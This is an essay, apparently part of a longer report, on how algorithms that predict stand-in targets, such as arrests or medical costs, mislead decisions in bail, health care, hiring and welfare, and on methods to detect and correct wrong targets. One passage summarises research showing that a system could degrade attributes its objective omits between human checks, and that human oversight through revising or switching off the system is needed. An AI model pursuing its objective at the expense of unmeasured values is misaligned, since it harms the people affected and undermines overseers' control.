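The objection about targets is much harder to answer in criminal justice. Suppose 1,000 defendants go home to a heavily policed neighbourhood and 1,000 to a lightly policed one, and 300 in each group commit a crime. If the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, they will arrest 150 people from the first group and 75 from the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as twice as dangerous, although both groups offended at the same rate. In the US, the first group is more likely to be Black. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can't measure reoffending itself, so they can't know how large this error is.

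This also affects comparisons between algorithms and people. A judge who realised that the two neighbourhoods were equally dangerous, and treated them alike, would seem worse at predicting crime than the model, because researchers would check both against arrests. People will appear to make more mistakes the more their judgement improves on the label.

The bail study's main result mostly avoids this problem, because a court knows who missed a hearing regardless of where the police patrol. Missing a hearing is only a stand-in for running away, since some people miss one because they can't get time off work. The study's findings about violent and other crime do rely on arrests. They are probably more trustworthy for violence than for drug possession, which the police mostly find by searching.

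### When prediction isn't enough

Wang and colleagues also say they have not come across a single public decision that is really like carrying an umbrella. In the surgery example, the model predicts who will survive the year, not who will benefit. Some survivors will have had serious complications, and some patients in severe pain might accept a high risk of dying for a chance of a few good months. For every futile operation the plan avoids, about four people who would have lived have to wait.

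Bail looks more like an umbrella problem, because jail reliably stops people from missing court. But the decision can affect the outcome in other ways. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and that reminding people of their court dates gets more of them to turn up. A model trained to predict who will miss court does not identify reminders as an option.

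A risk score also doesn't determine how much risk justifies jailing someone. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doesn't dispute the bail study's argument that better predictions would help whatever threshold society chooses, but he points out that the argument doesn't settle what the threshold should be. In a survey he describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People were so averse to jail that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify anyone who poses such a risk. Surveys about hypothetical crimes are not very reliable, but if this one is even roughly right, a judge who ranked defendants perfectly by risk could still jail far too many of them.

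### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about what algorithms should be compared with. Ludwig and colleagues mostly compare them with what people do now, and call human judgement "such a low bar that it is easy for algorithms to soar over it". Wang and colleagues compare them with what an institution could do instead, such as simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. For example, the US gave out its first Covid vaccines by category, with health workers and older people near the front. A model that ranked people by their risk of death might have saved more lives, but people could understand the categories, argue about them and work out when their turn would come.

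An algorithm can beat a simple rule, but that is harder than beating an unaided judge. In the college experiment, replacing a placement test with the algorithm sent 13.6 percentage points more students straight into college-level English, and pass rates did not fall. In another study that Ludwig and colleagues cite, an algorithm for predicting police misconduct did only modestly better than counting each officer's past incidents. An agency should therefore test a model against the best simple rule it can write, as well as against its staff.

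The two sides also disagree about whether builders can correct a bad target. The hospital algorithm supports those who think they can. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and a new target removed most of that gap. This change was possible because the hospital had records of patients' illnesses as well as their bills. No equivalent record of undetected crime exists, so a tool that predicts arrests can't be corrected in the same way.

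Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. They object that campaigners currently have to show that each new system does harm. An economist could reply that keeping the judges is also a choice, and that nobody ever required them to prove their accuracy. That is true, but it is a reason to test both the judges and the system. The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, because neither thinks that a good result on old data is enough to justify using a system on everyone.

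### What happened when officials used the scores

Most deployed tools advise a person, so their value depends on how that person uses the advice. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Ludwig and colleagues cite two US examples. In Kentucky, judges followed an algorithm's advice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. In Virginia, judges often overrode a different algorithm, and it produced no detectable change in crime or jailing.

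New York's tool has met similar resistance. It uses eight factors to predict whether a defendant will return to court, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation only about half the time for people charged with non-violent felonies, and less than a third of the time for those charged with violent ones. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports these figures. The judges may have been making the mistakes that the bail study found, but they may also have been worried about violence, which the tool doesn't predict, or about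 being blamed for it.

A randomised trial can show whether advice improves decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes one in which judges received a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others. The score did not make judges more accurate in deciding when to demand cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The bail study, which these results seem to contradict, used a much more complex model and involved different judges. Even the outcome of a hearing is hard to measure. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a similar trial in Utah, notes that someone a judge "releases" may stay in jail because of another case.

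The clearest case of an algorithm doing worse than people comes from Senegal, where tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a transparent risk score chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had chosen, and that those audits detected 47% less evasion. These figures come from the version published by the World Bank. Another version puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so only the size of the gap is uncertain. Inspectors may know things about local firms that no database contains. Ludwig and colleagues call this kind of knowledge people's main advantage over algorithms, but say that researchers still know too little about when it helps and when it merely distracts. Doctors at the hospital in the spending study had the same advantage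 and corrected very little.

### A better score or more places?

Organisations that ration help can also spend their money on helping more people. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a *prediction-access ratio*, which is the gain from slightly more places divided by the gain from a slightly better score. Suppose a programme can serve a small share *α* of the population, and its score explains a share *γ*² of the variation in how much people would benefit. If those benefits follow a bell curve, the ratio is roughly

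*γ*/*α*.

A rough calculation sets the average benefit to zero and measures benefits in standard deviations. If the cut-off lies *t* standard deviations above the average score, the next person in line can expect a benefit of *γt*, so one more place is worth *γt*. Improving the score raises *γ*, and each unit increase adds about *t* to the benefit of everyone served. Since the programme serves a share *α* of the population, the total gain is *αt*. The ratio of the value of adding places to the value of improving the score is therefore *γ*/*α*. If a score explains 4% of the variation (*γ* = 0.2) and the programme has room for 1% of people, the ratio is 20. Adding places is then the better use of money unless it costs over 20 times as much as an equal increase in *γ*.

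In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long people would stay out of work. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. To reach three-quarters of the people at greatest risk, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. At this level of accuracy, if the office could screen only a few jobseekers, expanding screening usually found more of the people at greatest risk than an equal increase in the share of variation explained. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the complex model, and caseworkers could explain it to the people it sorted.

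Prediction can still be useful. In *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) calculate that a German office with room for 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers would find 15 of those at greatest risk by choosing at random, and 42 by using a model. They also ask whether caseworkers should interview jobseekers over 35 whose last job is missing from the records. An interview takes one hour, and an extra screening place takes four. Interviewing everyone in this group would be worthwhile only if it reduced the model's errors for them by at least 20%, making its predictions better for them than for the average jobseeker. Interviewing only those close to the cut-off would need to reduce errors by less than 5% to be worthwhile.

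The second case is cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, where officials estimate poverty from a short survey. A survey costs about $13 and the payment is $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. Only surveyed households can receive payments, so here collecting data also gives people access. With a budget below about $1.5 billion a year, the best plan is to survey some households and spend the rest on payments. With a larger budget, it is to survey everyone.

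The balance between adding training places and improving the score changes when a wrong choice does harm. Job training takes time away from looking for work, so it can set back someone who would soon have found a job. In the German simulations, once that harm was large enough compared with the benefit, adding places made people worse off overall, and improving the score became the better investment.

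All of these calculations assume that the score predicts the right thing. If it predicts a stand-in, some of the money spent on accuracy will go into predicting the difference between the stand-in and the real target, as it did at the sales firm, whereas an extra place on a useful programme still helps whoever gets it. A doubtful target is therefore a reason to spend more on places and less on the score, as long as the places help people. Jail cells don't help the people held in them, and texting defendants the date of their hearing may be a cheaper alternative to improving the score.

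## How can a wrong target be found and corrected?

An organisation that doubts its target can replace it without scrapping the system. In a test, a new target removed most of the hospital algorithm's bias. But it was outside researchers who found the problem with the original target, years after hospitals had begun using the tool. Developers can check for a wrong target much earlier, and deployers can keep checking once a system is running.

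### Before building a model

A developer can test a target before training a model by imagining one that predicts it perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this thought experiment, which Alexandra Chouldechova and her co-authors proposed as the "Oracle Test". At the sales firm, a manager with a perfect forecast of first-year sales would still hire Ruth ahead of Daniel, so the problem must be the target. The test only reveals problems that the people running it can think of.

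Guerdan and colleagues also list five sources of bias in recorded outcomes, which can serve as a checklist.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from what people care about. | Supervisors' reviews stand in for job performance, and supervisors rate their friends generously. |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes. | A school tutored struggling pupils, who then passed. A model trained on the results rates similar pupils as safe without tutoring. |
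| Selective labels | The record has outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. | A child welfare agency sees which children enter foster care only among the cases it investigates. |
| Selection bias | Past decisions left some kinds of people out of the data. | Courts often denied bail to one group, so a model predicts re-arrest less accurately for that group. |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome. | Doctors treated the patients whose heart traces worried them. The data omit the traces, so the treatment looks harmful. |

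Measurement error can affect any system. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it usually does when an organisation lends, hires, treats or detains. A better label can fix measurement error, but correcting the others requires evidence of what would have happened under a different decision. That evidence usually comes from an experiment or something close to one.

### Comparing several targets

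Developers usually have time to try only a few targets, which they choose by intuition, because each one requires them to prepare the data, train a model and evaluate it. AI coding tools are making this process faster. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested whether speed leads to better choices.

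In one study, 48 students with some training in machine learning received data from a survey about the Covid-19 pandemic. Each had to choose targets for two models, one to identify students whose academic performance had suffered and one to identify students whose mental health had suffered. For each task, they could use any of ten survey answers or join two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. Software trained a model on each target they tried and immediately reported the model's sensitivity, the share of the target group that it found.

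Some students got no recommendations. Others saw the targets ranked by sensitivity, relevance, or both. The software estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal.

Students without recommendations started with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. Their final choices were significantly less relevant than those of students who saw relevance scores, and ranking by sensitivity alone had a similar effect. Students rated their choices as "moderately relevant" whichever version they used, so those who drifted seem not to have noticed.

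A slightly less relevant target can be the right choice. Doctors would like 12 hours' warning of sepsis, but a model that reliably gives three hours' warning may help them more. The relevance score is also a proxy. It matched the students' judgments about as well as they matched each other's, but medical spending might well have scored highly as a stand-in for medical need, because the score is based on wording. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be harder to mislead than students, and might also find such scores less useful.

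### Checking a model against other records

After building a model, developers can check it against outcomes it was not trained to predict. The three-model experiment on the hospital data did this by comparing how well each model found patients who ranked high on the other two targets. But the records of those other outcomes may be biased too.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when comparing groups with the same score is informative. Suppose a hospital compares the number of diagnoses among Black and White patients with the same score. If diagnoses depend only on how ill people are, a difference between the groups reflects a real difference in illness. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the counts could match even though the Black patients are sicker. Even unbiased records can be too noisy to show a real difference.

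Making a model fairer according to a biased record can make it less fair. Suppose a model gives equally ill patients equal scores, but hospitals spend less on the Black patients. If spending is used to measure illness, the scores will look too high for Black patients. A developer who tries to correct this by fitting a separate model to each group's spending will lower Black patients' scores, and equally ill patients will no longer get equal scores.

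### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Psychologists expect a questionnaire about depression to measure depression better than it measures anxiety, a property they call *discriminant validity*. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this idea into a statistical test of whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than one it should not be predicting. With several acceptable outcomes, the test works like this:

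1. Choose the acceptable outcomes, such as grades and exam results, and an unacceptable one, such as race.
2. Set aside some of the records and use them to convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately. Statisticians call this calibration.
3. For each person in the other records, measure how far each probability was from the truth, and rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
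4. Average the rank of the unacceptable outcome across everyone.
5. Shuffle each person's results among the outcomes at random, many times, to see what averages chance would produce.

The model passes if it predicts the unacceptable outcome worse than the others by a margin that would rarely arise by chance. Any other result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking race or the sample may be too small. Coston advises collecting more data first. If the model still doesn't pass, its developers should reconsider the target instead of adjusting the model until it does.

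Coston tried this on a model that used entrance-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes tested for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of people.

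The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After calibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, which is close to the truth for 93% of them. A score with no information about first-year grades would give everyone a 50% chance of beating the median. So race would rank ahead of those grades for most people even if the score were unrelated to race. Coston argues that calibration prevents such differences from distorting the comparison, but calibration doesn't remove this one. The imbalance in the data may also explain why a second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either, although its scores were much less correlated with race (0.10, against 0.39 for the first model).

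Coston also provides stronger evidence, from random pairs of people. The first model scored a white person above a non-white person 89% of the time, but it scored a person with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. Group sizes don't affect this comparison, and 63% is a poor result for a model meant to predict grades.

Coston also tested whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black. Both results were inconclusive, though the comparison with being Black only narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). Passing would have proved little, since re-arrest is itself a doubtful measure of crime. The test can't check whether the outcomes listed as acceptable are the right ones. A hospital that listed spending as acceptable could have passed by showing that its algorithm predicted spending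 better than race, and kept the wrong target.

### Correcting a faulty record

If developers know how often a record is wrong, they can sometimes work back to the truth. Suppose a hospital uses high costs as a sign of great medical need. Let *y* be the share of a group of patients with high costs, *a* the chance that a patient without great need has high costs anyway, and *b* the chance that a patient with great need doesn't. The share who really have great need is

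(*y* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

But the decision can change these error rates. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and colleagues reanalysed data from the hospital study. Among patients outside the care programme, *a* was 0.37 and *b* was 0.39. Among those enrolled, *a* was 0.64 and *b* was 0.13, which would make sense if closer supervision raises costs.

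Suppose 75% of one group of enrolled patients have high costs, compared with 50% of a group outside the programme. The formula puts the share with great need at 48% in the enrolled group and 54% in the other, so great need is more common outside the programme even though high costs are less common there.

The researchers built a training method that uses separate error rates for each decision and corrects for who received it. In simulations where the method was given the correct error rates, its predictions were right 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 47% to 56% for an ordinary model trained on the faulty record. When the method had to estimate the error rates, its accuracy was 65% to 69%.

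Developers rarely know the error rates, and small mistakes in them can change the result substantially. If *a* for enrolled patients were 0.69 instead of 0.64, the 48% in the example would fall to 33%. Estimating the rates takes outside knowledge, such as how common an illness really is. The method also assumes that everyone who receives the same decision has the same error rates. The researchers admit this may be unreasonable for the hospital data, where spending understated Black patients' needs in particular.

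### When extra data makes decisions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. This can backfire, as it did with the sales firm's extra question. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, offer a rule for spotting harmful inputs. Under this rule, developers compare people who are alike on the model's other inputs. They leave out the extra input if it goes with a higher value of the recorded target but a lower value of the real one, or the reverse.

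Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two men have two past arrests each. Police catch half of all offences where the first man lives and a quarter where the second lives, so the first has probably committed four offences and the second eight. Past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, so suppose each man's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of six. The first will commit five offences and the second seven, but police will arrest the first man 2.5 times on average and the second only 1.75 times.

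A model that uses only past arrests gives the two men the same score. If it also uses where they live, it predicts arrests better and rates the first man as the greater risk, although he will commit fewer crimes.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a full record of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county and simulated the crimes people went on to commit. Leaving out location improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, but made the predictions worse if they offended sufficiently more.

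Health records allow a more direct check. The same researchers used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict medical costs. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the care programme. It also selected more Black patients.

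Extra inputs generally help if the target differs from the truth only by random noise. To find out whether this is so, the researchers suggest measuring the real outcome for a small sample of people. Even a sample too small to train a model on may be large enough to show which inputs do harm.

### Revising the objective in use

A target that starts out reasonable may become unreasonable as a system neglects whatever the target leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who checks a system at regular intervals and can leave its objective alone, change it or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, these checks guarantee nothing, because between two of them the system could make a trivial gain by ruining something its objective omits. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

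Regular updates to a system's objective can provably guarantee improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often a person checks, and leaves that person free to change the objective.

If the system can also hold omitted attributes constant, updates can reach the best outcome. In the content-ranking example, ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being started at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. Suppose the first objective includes only revenue and diversity, and the system holds the other two constant. Revenue and diversity both settle at about 4.9. The designer then switches to quality and well-being, which both settle at about 5.1. Utility is now almost 20, the maximum, although neither objective included more than two attributes.

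To choose those pairs, the designer had to know the levels of all four attributes, including well-being, which was hard to measure. But occasional measurements may be enough. A yearly survey of users would be too slow to train a feed on, but it could show that well-being was falling.

### Auditing refusals at random

Appeals reveal mistakes only in contested refusals, so the figures alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit were compatible with an error rate of 5% or 50%. Independent experts could distinguish between these rates by re-examining 400 refusals chosen at random. In 19 audits out of 20, they would find an error rate between about 3% and 7% if 5% of all refusals were wrong, or between 45% and 55% if half were.

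A federal quality programme already has US states investigate random samples of denied unemployment claims as well as paid ones.

An error profile for each group of people needs a larger sample. If only 40 of the 400 cases come from one group and 20% of that group's refusals are wrong, the estimate of that rate could be 12 percentage points too high or too low.

The auditors also have to judge each case by the intended goal. An auditor who checked only that Robodebt's software had divided annual incomes correctly would have missed the mistake in Mia's debt, which was obvious from her payslips.

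No such evidence exists for Daniel, because he never did the job. To learn how good rejected applicants are, the sales firm would have to hire a few of them at random. A lender could make a few loans to people below its cut-off. This costs more than reading files, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random. The New York bail researchers avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges.

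### What human reviewers catch

Human review is a common safeguard with a mixed record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff, who could compare the score with what the caller had told them, were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong.

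That was a fault in the scores. A wrong target may be harder for a reviewer to notice, because it produces scores that look sensible. Doctors at the hospital in the spending study knew their patients but still corrected very little. VA staff who worked from incomplete software summaries often decided claims wrongly.

Reviewers might do better if they judged the case before seeing the score, and if the organisation told them what the decision was meant to achieve. A random audit could test this by including refusals that reviewers had upheld.

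### Who will pay for the evidence?

All of these methods need evidence of the intended goal that doesn't come from the target, such as diagnoses alongside bills or payslips alongside annual totals. Somebody also needs a reason to collect it. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 refusals, 5% of them wrong, and keeps $500 from each wrong one. Auditing 400 refusals at $500 each would cost it $200,000, and if it then corrected all 5,000 mistakes, it would lose another $2.5 million. If each mistake costs a patient $2,000, patients lose $10 million in total, but they can't order an audit. A regulator, a court or a government programme that pays the insurer may be able to.
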